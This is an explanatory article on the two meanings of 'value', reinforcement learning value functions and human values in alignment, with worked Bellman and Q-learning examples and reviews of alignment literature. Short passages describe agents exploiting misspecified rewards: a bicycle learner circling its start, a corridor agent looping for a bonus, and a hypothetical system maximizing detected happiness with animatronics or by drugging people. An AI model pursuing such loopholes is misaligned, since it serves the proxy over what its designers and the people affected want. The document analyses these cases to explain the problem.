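# Two meanings of "value" in AI alignment: reinforcement learning value functions and human values

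## What are the two things called "value"?

In artificial intelligence the word "value" has two established meanings, and a sentence such as "the agent learned our values" can be true in one of them and false in the other. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, a value is a number: the total reward that the program can expect to collect from a given situation onward. In AI alignment, the research field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, values are the things people care about or ought to care about, such as honesty or the welfare of their children. (Researchers disagree about what exactly "human values" covers.)

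Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot and gives it a point for every bin it empties. In the technical sense, "the agent learned our values" means that the robot can accurately estimate, from anywhere in the building, how many points lie ahead of it. The values are "ours" only in that the company wrote the scoring rule. In the alignment sense, the phrase means that the robot has taken on what matters to the people in the building, which is a much larger claim. A robot could predict its points perfectly and still clatter about beside a sleeping child. Conversely, a chatbot may give a fair account of a community's moral views even though no part of it estimates a value function. The phrase "value learning" is ambiguous in the same way, since it means estimating a value function in reinforcement learning and getting a machine to learn human values in alignment.

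### Ends and means

Part of the difference between the two senses matches the distinction philosophers draw between instrumental and final value. Suppose a woman buys a train ticket to spend a weekend with an old friend. The ticket has instrumental value because it matters to her only for what it leads to, while the weekend has final value because it is worth having for its own sake.

Instrumental value depends heavily on facts. If the railway cancels the train, the ticket becomes useless to her, though she cares about her friend as much as before. She can also be wrong about the ticket's worth simply because she misread the timetable. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can be wrong about what is worth having for its own sake. Many things have both kinds of value. For example, she may also enjoy the train ride itself.

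The vocabulary varies between authors. The EA Forum's reference page *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* contrasts instrumental with "intrinsic" value and gives "terminal value" as another name for the latter. Zimmerman and Bradley (2025), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, list "in itself" and "for its own sake" among the phrases that philosophers use for intrinsic value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe a more careful usage in which those two phrases mean different things. An object has intrinsic value so far as its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. The two can differ, although they note that the distinction appears to make no difference on the traditional view. For example, somebody may treasure a broken watch for its own sake because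 her grandfather wore it, and its value then depends on its history rather than its internal properties. "Final" is the safer word for a comparison with reinforcement learning, where the relevant distinction is whether something matters as an end or as a means.

### Building the technical sense

Reinforcement learning models a decision-maker, called the agent, and its surroundings. At each step the surroundings are in some state, s, and the agent chooses an action, a. The surroundings then move to a new state, s′ (read "s prime"), and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The task or its designers determine which rewards follow which events.

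*Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024), a philosophical paper on the place of values in thought, illustrates the picture with tic-tac-toe. For the player who draws the O's, the states are the possible boards and the actions are the moves open to her on her turn. The next state is the board after her opponent has replied. At the end of the game, she receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, or −1 for a loss.

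She cannot be sure what her opponent will do, so the model must include probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the board got there. Mathematicians call this the Markov property, and the whole model is a Markov decision process.

In the technical sense, a value belongs to a state, and somebody has to decide what counts as a state, which is not obvious even in tic-tac-toe. Aronowitz points out that players tend to take more risks when they are ahead over a series of games, so an experienced player might do better to treat the board and the running score together as the state. Identical boards may then have different values, although they would have the same value if the state were the board alone.

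A policy, usually written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the policy assigns that action probability 1.

Next comes the return, the sum of rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it and so on, then the return G is

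G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step, 9 if it arrives one step later, and 8.1 a step after that. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the total finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever would otherwise add up to infinity, but with γ = 0.9 it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

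Everything is now in place for the definition. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts in that state and follows that policy:

Vπ(s) = E( G | start in s, then follow π )

Here E means the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. (This is another use of the word "value".) The value function, Vπ, assigns the expected return to every state. A related function, Qπ(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent starts in s, takes action a first, regardless of what the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on.

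### The Bellman equations

The formula for the return contains a useful regularity. Everything after r₁ is just the return counted from the next step, multiplied once by γ. So the return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which carries the name of the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

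Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′) )

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a. The large brackets contain that reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Σₛ′ adds this up over all possible next states, weighting each by its probability, and Σₐ does the same over the actions the policy might choose. The value of a state is therefore the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. There is one such equation for each state, so a task with a hundred states gives a hundred equations in a hundred unknowns.

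For the best possible policy the equation changes in one place. The agent no longer averages over the actions that some given rule would pick, because it takes the action with the highest score:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) )

The star marks the values under a best policy, and maxₐ means "the largest result that any action gives". The version for actions is

Q∗(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) )

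where a′ runs over the actions open to the agent in the next state. An agent that has Q∗ needs no foresight at all. It looks up the scores of the actions available where it stands and takes the highest, since each score already includes the consequences further on.

### An example by hand

An example task has three states: an Entrance, a Corridor and an Exit. Moving from the Entrance to the Corridor gives a reward of −1, as does moving back. Moving from the Corridor to the Exit gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Staying put gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each action in a given state leads to one next state with probability 1, so the sums over next states disappear.

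Under the policy of always moving toward the Exit, the value of the Exit is 0 because no reward follows once the task has ended. The value of the Corridor is 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, and the value of the Entrance is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Under a policy of never moving, the Entrance and the Corridor would both have a value of 0. One can check that no policy does better than the first by putting its values into the equation for the best policy and comparing the actions.

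| State | Action | Reward now | Discounted value of next state | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Go to the Exit | 10 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 10 |
| Corridor | Stay put | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Corridor | Go back to the Entrance | −1 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Entrance | Go to the Corridor | −1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8 |
| Entrance | Stay put | 0 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 7.2 |

The highest score is 10 in the Corridor and 8 at the Entrance, so the values are correct. The Entrance scores 8 even though the next step from it has a reward of −1. An agent that considered only the next reward would stay at the Entrance forever, because 0 is better than −1, while an agent that chooses by value accepts the −1 and moves on.

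The table seems circular because it uses the values 10 and 8 to confirm those same values. Value iteration finds them from scratch. It starts with a value of 0 everywhere, then repeatedly applies the equation for the best policy. In the first round, the Corridor rises to 10 because the prize is one step away. The Entrance stays at 0 because moving on appears to give a reward of −1 and lead to a place worth 0. In the second round, using the Corridor's new value, the Entrance rises to −1 + 9 = 8. A third round changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

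Value iteration needs a full description of the task. A learning agent usually has none and must work from experience, and this is where the technical sense of "the agent learned" comes in. Aronowitz gives the formula for one common method, Q-learning. After each action the agent nudges its old estimate toward a fresh one, made up of the reward that it just received plus the discounted score of the best action in the state where it landed:

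new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) )

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α is 0.5, every estimate starts at 0, and the agent happens to walk straight through. Its estimate for leaving the Entrance falls to −0.5, because so far that move has brought only a penalty. Its estimate for leaving by the Exit rises to 5. If the agent starts again and always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will never leave the Entrance, because staying put scores 0 and moving scores −0.5. Designers therefore make the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. Eventually a random move takes it into the Corridor again, and this time the formula uses the 5 recorded there. The estimate for leaving the Entrance rises to 1.5, and after a third walk it reaches 3.625. With more walks, the two estimates climb toward 8 and 10.

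Real tasks have far too many states for a table, so engineers train a neural network to estimate the value function. When the network's predictions of return guide the training of a separate policy, engineers call the network a critic or a value model.

### Rewards first, values second

During those walks, experience corrected the agent's mistaken estimate of −0.5. The reward of −1 could not be mistaken in that way, because it was part of the task and the agent had nothing to check it against. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describe the relation in a passage that Roff (2020) quotes in *Expected Utilitarianism*: "Rewards are in a sense primary, whereas values, as predictions of rewards, are secondary." They add that an agent with no rewards to predict would have no values, and that it estimates values only to collect more reward,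 but that values are the greater concern in making decisions. In the example, setting every reward to zero would make every value zero, but at the Entrance the agent has only the values to guide its choice of direction.

This is close to the relation between the weekend and the ticket. Aronowitz draws the parallel in nearly those terms, contrasting the "instrumental expected value of actions" with the "intrinsic reward of outcomes". So the field uses the word "value" mainly for means, whereas a person who talks about her values usually has ends in mind. The parallel is a little loose. Q∗ for stepping through the Exit is 10, and all of that 10 is reward, since nothing follows it, so a value in the technical sense can include an end as well as the means to it. A reward also serves as an end only within the calculation, because a designer can attach +10 to anything, including things that no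 one wants.

Roff's own use of the passage shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses. Sutton and Barto write that an agent chooses its actions on the basis of "value judgments". Roff takes a value judgment to be a judgment about which behaviours contain "worth", and argues that a reinforcement learning agent resembles a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by how much pleasure it will bring. Sutton and Barto's sentence doesn't support that reading. In the Corridor example, the agent's value judgment at the Entrance is a comparison of 8 with 7.2, and both numbers are forecasts. Roff does separate two kinds of worth in a footnote: whatever the agent will likely choose once it has taken discounted future states into account, and what the designers' choice of reward indicates about what they desire or think right. The footnote is more careful than the main argument, because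 only the second kind has anything to do with what people care about.

### Where the technical word came from

The mathematics goes back to Bellman's work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1949 he began studying decisions made in several stages there, a subject he called dynamic programming. In passages from his autobiography, collected in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he recalls choosing "programming" instead of "planning".

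Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, has most of the modern apparatus, including states, decisions, policies and a "principle of optimality": whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must form a best policy for the state it produced. The modern term "value" is mostly missing. Bellman writes f for what is now V and calls it "return". In his basic formulation, all the return comes from the final state, and gains along the way first appear in the examples. In one example, there are two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a delicate machine that may break down for good each time it is used. He defines f as the expected amount of gold mined before the breakdown under a best policy. For each mine, he adds the gold from the next dig to the f of what would then remain, and multiplies the sum by the chance that the machine survives. The larger of the two results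 is f. This equation has nearly the same form as the one for V∗, with the chance of survival reducing the weight of future gold much as a discount factor does. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, still wrote f.

Bellman's 1954 paper uses the word "value" in two senses. He writes that when chance is involved, one must "measure the value of a policy in terms of some average value" of the final result. The first "value" means how good the policy is, and the second has its usual mathematical meaning, the number that a function yields. Bellman doesn't comment on the difference, and both uses probably contributed to the later term.

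Game theory supplied a more exact precedent. In a two-player game where one wins what the other loses, the "value" is the average payoff each side can secure against the other's best play. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Lloyd Shapley with defining stochastic games in 1953 and proving that the competitive ones have a discounted value. A stochastic game moves from state to state, so Shapley's result already connected the word "value" with states and discounting. Bellman knew of work in this area. His paper has a section on games in which two players try to ruin each other, and it ends by referring readers to a recent paper by Shapley.

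That suggests, but does not show, that someone took the term from games. Howard (2002) describes an early application to a company's catalogue business, in which value iteration found the best policy. That policy differed from the one that would have maximized the immediate return, because it balanced this return against the effect on future states. It was predicted to increase profit by several million dollars a year. Howard was writing decades later, so his account cannot establish when the word came into use.

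Ethics plays no part in this. Bellman calls a policy optimal if it is the most advantageous "according to some preassigned criterion", and the theory does not specify where the criterion should come from. He was aware of this gap. In his autobiography, he asked why mathematics and computers could not handle the meaningful problems of society, and answered that people do not understand the consequences of their decisions and that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

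## What do alignment researchers mean by human values?

In alignment research, "human values" can refer to what is actually good or right, what a person cares about, what a person chooses, or what a person would want after careful reflection. Most of the time these agree well enough that nobody needs to say which one they mean. But two people who disagree about human values may be talking about different things. They also can't settle the disagreement by calculation, as two engineers can with the value of a state once they agree on the task and the policy.

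Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to spend a spare £3,000 in line with his values. His bank records show that for years he has put his spare money into a betting app, so if his values are what he chooses, the money goes there. If his values are what he says he cares about, it goes toward law school fees for his son, whom he badly wants to see become the first lawyer in the family. But the son secretly hates law, and if the father knew this and had time to think it over, he would want to pay for the carpentry course his son has been looking at. The man also owes his sister £3,000, which is overdue and which she needs for rent. Most people would say that the right thing is to pay her back, although the man, even after reflection, would put his son first.

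He may have wanted the law degree only for the sake of his son's happiness, in which case the new information changes his view of the means but not his goal. But an assistant that acted on what he said he wanted would still pay the wrong fees.

The four readings also require different evidence. The assistant can look up what the man chooses and ask him what he cares about. It can only estimate what he would want after reflection, because the reflection hasn't happened. Even complete information about his wishes wouldn't establish whether he ought to repay his sister.

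### How "value" entered alignment

People worried about giving machines the wrong purpose before they described the problem in terms of "values". *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they "really desire".

According to *Value learning*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, several proposals for building human values into a powerful AI appeared between about 2004 and 2010. The best known, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, aimed at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which is the reflective sense of "value". The page credits the idea of value learning to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). That paper argued against simply using reinforcement learning, because a reinforcement learning agent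 maximizes particular rewards, which can diverge from what people value. It proposed an agent that maximizes a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and must learn which function is right. So in alignment, "value learning" began as the name of an alternative to plain reinforcement learning, a field that already used the same words for estimating a value function.

*Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares such a machine to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. He acts on his best guess while he tries to find out more about her.

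In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that understanding what people want isn't enough to make a machine do it. Humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Likewise, a machine could understand what its designers want and still not pursue it, unless they built it to act on that understanding.

Soares thinks that writing the right goal by hand is close to hopeless. He discusses an earlier proposal to train a program to recognise positive emotions in faces and voices, and then have a powerful system produce as many of those emotions as possible. The highest-scoring plan would be to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that the program classifies as happy. If the designers forbid animatronics, the system will turn to the best plan still allowed, perhaps drugging people, because it is still maximizing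 the same count.

Soares's alternative borrows from image recognition. Nobody can write down a rule for spotting cats, but engineers can train a program on labelled pictures, and perhaps they could train one on labelled outcomes in the same way. However, designers may leave out an example because it seems too obvious to include. If every happy-looking thing in the training data is a real person, nothing in the data trains the system to favour real people over animatronics. He therefore considers a system that builds a model of its operators and infers their preferences from that model.

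That last step changes the target from values to preferences, and the difference matters for the man with the betting app. In the paper's abstract, Soares moves without comment from systems that "learn what to value" to systems that "model the preferences of their operators". Armstrong (2015) begins the introduction to *Motivated Value Selection* with the difficulty of coding "values (or preferences)" into an agent, as if the two were interchangeable.

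Researchers usually cite Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for the idea of "value alignment", particularly his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In 2016, he and three colleagues published an influential paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person, works out what she is trying to maximize and helps her get it. A reward function represents whatever she values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) found that publication on value alignment began in earnest around 2015, and that the 2016 paper was prominent throughout the work they surveyed.

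### Gabriel's six targets

By 2020 there were many similar-sounding statements of what AI should align with. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, points out that some referred to desires, some to intentions and some to values, and that "value" can serve as a "place-holder for many things". He distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, mostly for the simple case of one person and one machine.

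| Target | What the agent does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may be an addict, or resigned to having too little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to hurt others |
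| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | People disagree about morality, and somebody has to choose |

Interests add a fifth answer to those given by the four senses above. What is best for the man with £3,000 may well be treatment for his gambling. Gabriel views this target favourably. People disagree about the details of well-being, but most accept a core that includes health, security, education and relationships. An agent that served those interests would not help anyone to harm themselves. It would still need a way to weigh one person's interests against another's, and to decide whether animals and future generations count.

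Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences matter most for later work, because revealed preferences are the target closest to the data that engineers collect. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, and some of their preferences are malicious. They also have preferences about how others should live, including others' sexuality. Finally, people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with little opportunity or hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than those who grew up in comfort. A machine that treated such people's modest choices as their values would keep giving them little.

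Informed preferences are free of factual errors, but they can't be observed directly, because somebody has to decide how to correct the preferences that people actually show. They can also include bad goals. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal. Kant, Parfit and others held that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but philosophers don't agree on which goals it rules out.

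Gabriel himself favours values, but his wording covers two of the four senses. He describes values as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, yet he also lets the individual or society define what the agent ought to do. These two senses conflict whenever a society is wrong about what is good. Gabriel recognises this problem and says that in practice designers can only align a machine with beliefs about value, not with value itself. He adds that this can be worth doing even if there are no moral facts, because shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate. He concludes that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles among people who disagree, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. This is a reasonable political answer, but it leaves "human values" to mean whatever a fair procedure selects, which differs from what any particular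 person cares about.

### Two reviews of the literature

Two groups of researchers have since read through large numbers of alignment papers to see how the authors use these words.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these, ranked them by citations, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered questions such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as preferences or as principles.

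Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% base values on principles. Most treat values as measurable (90%) and do not specify which group of people's values they mean (91%). Some use "values" interchangeably with "intentions", and in one case with "ideologies".

These figures call for some caution because the raters often disagreed. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70%. Raters agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which is the source of the headline result, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.22. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It also tends to be low when most of the answers are the same, so it may slightly understate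 agreement here. Agreement was better on the choice between preferences and principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. Smart and colleagues also report that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but this figure should carry little weight because their raters agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

The choice of sample may skew the 82% figure. The four starting papers all deal with learning from human feedback, which mostly means asking people which of two outputs they prefer, so papers that cite them are likely to work with preferences. The figure probably describes this line of work better than it describes alignment research as a whole. The sample less easily explains the lack of definitions, because a paper on preference training can still define values.

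McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers on value alignment up to November 2023 and found 734. After screening these and adding 44 papers from bibliographies, they had 172. They analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 and the full text of 85. One person did all the coding, sorting passages into themes identified along the way, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

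McKinlay and colleagues complain that definitions of value alignment are diverse and often shallow, and that some papers give none. Some authors define it as matching the objective functions of humans and machines. Others state a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and still others write about matching social norms to values. McKinlay and colleagues name papers with no definition but don't count them. A count would have meant little, because they screened for papers that tried to define the term, which if anything makes missing definitions look rarer than they are.

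They also found authors using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and suggest a way to distinguish them. Values are the most general, goals are what values lead to in a particular setting, and preferences rank the options based on both. In the earlier example, the father's concern for his son would be a value, getting him trained for a trade he likes would be a goal, and choosing the carpentry course over law school would be a preference.

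The two groups seem to draw on somewhat different literatures. Most of the papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed took their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes a fixed set of basic values that people in all cultures share but rank differently. Papers on training language models rely instead on preference data, so they use "values" to refer to a record of clicks rather than a psychological theory.

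Neither group set out to study the confusion with value functions, though McKinlay and colleagues had to exclude papers that used "values" in a sense unrelated to ethics or society. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the "overloading of the term" complicates the literature, because the same papers use it for both a numerical estimate of future reward and a moral or ethical principle, and don't always distinguish the two. His description of the second sense also seems too neat, since few of the papers counted by Smart and colleagues treat values as principles.

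### Can preferences stand in for values?

Smart and colleagues build on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), which argues against what it calls the preferentist approach. According to the paper, the dominant practice in alignment assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality can be understood as satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that designers should align machines with people's preferences so that the machines are safe and act in line with people's values. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, makes the same point about systems already in wide use, but it relies on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and adds no separate evidence.

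One of their main objections is that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates, as "loyal" and "cruel" do. Suppose two nurses stay late, one because she is devoted to a patient and the other because she is afraid of her manager. Their recorded preferences are identical, since each ranked staying above going home. When the manager goes on holiday, the frightened nurse will leave on time and the devoted one will still stay late, but a machine couldn't predict this from their rankings. The reasons behind a choice are part of what a person values, and they affect what she will want when circumstances change.

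The practical argument for using preferences is that engineers can measure them. Gabriel, despite his objections, grants that machines can get data on revealed preferences and that economists have studied them well. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites the reader to say which is better. There is no correct answer or formula for finding one, but people can say which poem they like, and engineers can train a model on enough of these judgements. An account of values is unlikely to replace preferences, however accurate it is, unless it gives engineers something to collect. Some of the critics are working on a replacement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-wrote, proposes "thick models of value" for AI systems and institutions.

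Engineers can record which of two answers somebody picked, but it is less clear whether that record measures a stable preference. Lambert notes that the way a screen displays the options affects what people choose, and that people's preferences can shift as they label one example after another, while the training method treats every judgement as independent.

More data of the same kind would not settle what a person values either. Gabriel points to work by Andrew Ng and Russell, who found that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. He adds that it may be impossible to choose among the explanations without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. The betting records fit both a man who loves gambling and one who hates it but can't stop. This is probably the strongest objection to relying on choices, and it doesn't depend on any particular theory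 of what values are.

Engineers can also collect data by asking people for their reasons. McKinlay and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Siebert and colleagues tried to estimate how individuals rank their values. Estimates based on both people's choices and their stated motivations were only slightly better than estimates based on stated motivations alone. So the argument from measurement supports collecting reasons at least as much as collecting choices.

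Using preferences to stand for human values is easiest to defend when researchers make modest claims about what those preferences represent. Lambert says that work on human feedback mostly aims to improve performance on specific skills, not to calibrate models to specific values. Smart and colleagues quote the OpenAI team that used human feedback to train GPT-3 in 2022, which wrote that its procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly its own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

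## How does a value function differ from what a person values?

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state depends on the rewards, the agent's policy, the discount factor and how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A change in any of the last three can change the value even if every reward stays the same. What people care about for its own sake doesn't normally change for such reasons.

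In the example with the Entrance, the Corridor and the Exit, the Entrance has a value of 8 when the agent walks straight out and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent instead walks back and forth between the Entrance and the Corridor forever, it receives −1 on every step, so the value of the Entrance is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If the agent follows the best policy but the discount factor is 0.5, the Corridor is still worth 10, but that 10 counts for only half from the Entrance, so the Entrance has a value of −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4. If the discount factor is 0.9 but the exit is locked, the agent can do no better than stay where it is, and the best value of the Entrance is 0.

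The scoring has not changed. A step between the Entrance and the Corridor still gives −1, and going through the exit would still give 10 if the agent could open the door.

The discount factor is the least clear of these cases because patience may be part of what a person values, whereas a locked door is a fact about the building. If the discount factor is below 0.1, the best policy is never to leave the Entrance, because the discounted prize is worth less than the penalty on the way. A person who never thought a later benefit was worth a little trouble now would arguably have unusual values, not just unusual expectations about the future.

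### Changing the rewards but not the behaviour

Designers can also change both the rewards and the values without changing the best behaviour. They often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, which is called reward shaping, but this can backfire. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on that paper, quotes a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. The same problem arises in the Corridor if the designer adds a bonus of 5 for each step from the Entrance to the Corridor. Walking back and forth forever is then worth about 16.3 at the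 Entrance, while leaving is worth 13.

The safe method is potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, written Φ (phi), and adds this term to the reward for each move:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added reward is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. The agent gains by moving to a state with a high potential but loses reward when it moves away, so it can't come out ahead by going in circles. The best policies stay the same, but each state's value under those policies falls by that state's potential.

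The proof is short because the added terms cancel along any path. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that after T steps, the return has changed by γᵀ times the potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the last state's term shrinks to zero. The remaining change depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can affect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change to the rewards other than shaping, multiplying them all by a positive number, or adding a constant might change which policy is best.

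Suppose the designer sets each state's potential to that state's best value, which is 8 for the Entrance, 10 for the Corridor and 0 for the Exit.

| Move | Old reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance to Corridor | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1 | 0 |
| Stay at the Entrance | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Corridor to Exit | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Stay in the Corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
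| Corridor to Entrance | −1 | 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −2.8 | −3.8 |

Every best value is now 0. The right move in each state gives 0 and every other move gives less, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would walk straight out. Klassen notes that these potentials would make learning easy. But a designer who already knew the best values would not need a learning agent, so in practice she has to guess them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent makes the same updates whether it receives the designer's guess through shaping rewards or starts with it as its first estimates.

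Shaping changes the rewards as well as the values. In the table, the reward for going through the exit falls from 10 to 0. The same behaviour is therefore best under two different reward functions, each with its own value function, and an observer can't tell from the behaviour which pair the agent has.

As with the betting records, the ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows this for demonstrations of expert behaviour and for judgements about which of two sequences of actions is better. The paper adds that the ambiguity is often harmless, because the candidate reward functions may all lead to the same behaviour. The two reward functions in the table do so when the discount factor is 0.9. With a discount factor of 0, the agent with the old rewards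 stays at the Entrance, while the agent with the new rewards leaves, because 0 is better than −0.8.

### Forecasts and standards

The main differences between a value function and a person's values are these:

| | Value function | What a person values |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Forecasts the return | Sets the standard for things going well |
| Means and ends | Adds them up in one number | Can usually tell them apart |
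| Scale | Puts all states on one scale | May include things that can't be compared |
| Correction | By outcomes | By reflection |

The right-hand column describes final values. Instrumental values, like that of the train ticket, are much closer to a value function.

Once the exit is locked, the correct value for the Entrance is 0, and an agent that still estimated 8 would be making a mistake, but a prisoner who still values freedom in a locked cell is not. Some prisoners do stop caring about freedom, much as Sen observed that people can reconcile themselves to deprivation. Most people would see that as another harm prison had done, rather than as the correction of a mistake.

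### Moore's isolation test

The value of 8 at the Entrance is a discounted prize of 9 minus a penalty of 1. A state that gave a reward of 8 at once and led nowhere would have the same value. For many purposes, people need to know whether a state's value comes from its immediate reward or from what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant observes. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she is only thinking of her health.

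According to Zimmerman and Bradley, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed identifying ends by imagining that a thing exists "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would be good. A moment of happiness arguably passes this test, but a banknote fails because it is useless with nothing to buy.

The Corridor fails too. Without the Exit, its best value drops from 10 to 0, so all of its value came from what followed. The value function assigns 10 to the Corridor, which matters only as a way out, and 0 to the Exit, where the agent is going. This odd result depends partly on the designer's choice to attach the reward to the move into the Exit rather than to being there. But with either choice, the Corridor has a high value that comes entirely from the Exit.

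An observer can run a rough version of Moore's test by locking the door. Suppose a second agent receives 1 for each step toward the Exit, −1 for a step back and 0 for staying put. With the door open, both agents walk straight out. With the door locked, the original agent stays at the Entrance, but the second still walks to the Corridor because it is rewarded for that step. Changing the surroundings can therefore sometimes reveal a difference in rewards that doesn't show when the door is open. The test doesn't always work, because an agent with the shaped rewards from the table would also stay at the Entrance when the door is locked, even though each of its rewards differs from the original.

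Philosophers have criticised the test. The grandfather's watch would fail it, and so would the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which Shelly Kagan suggests may be good for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that such value belongs to the object and can't be traced back to the intrinsic value of some larger state that includes it. Christine Korsgaard notes that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes, but only if they are useful. If she is right, something can be an end partly because it is a means, and people don't separate the two as neatly as the comparison above suggests.

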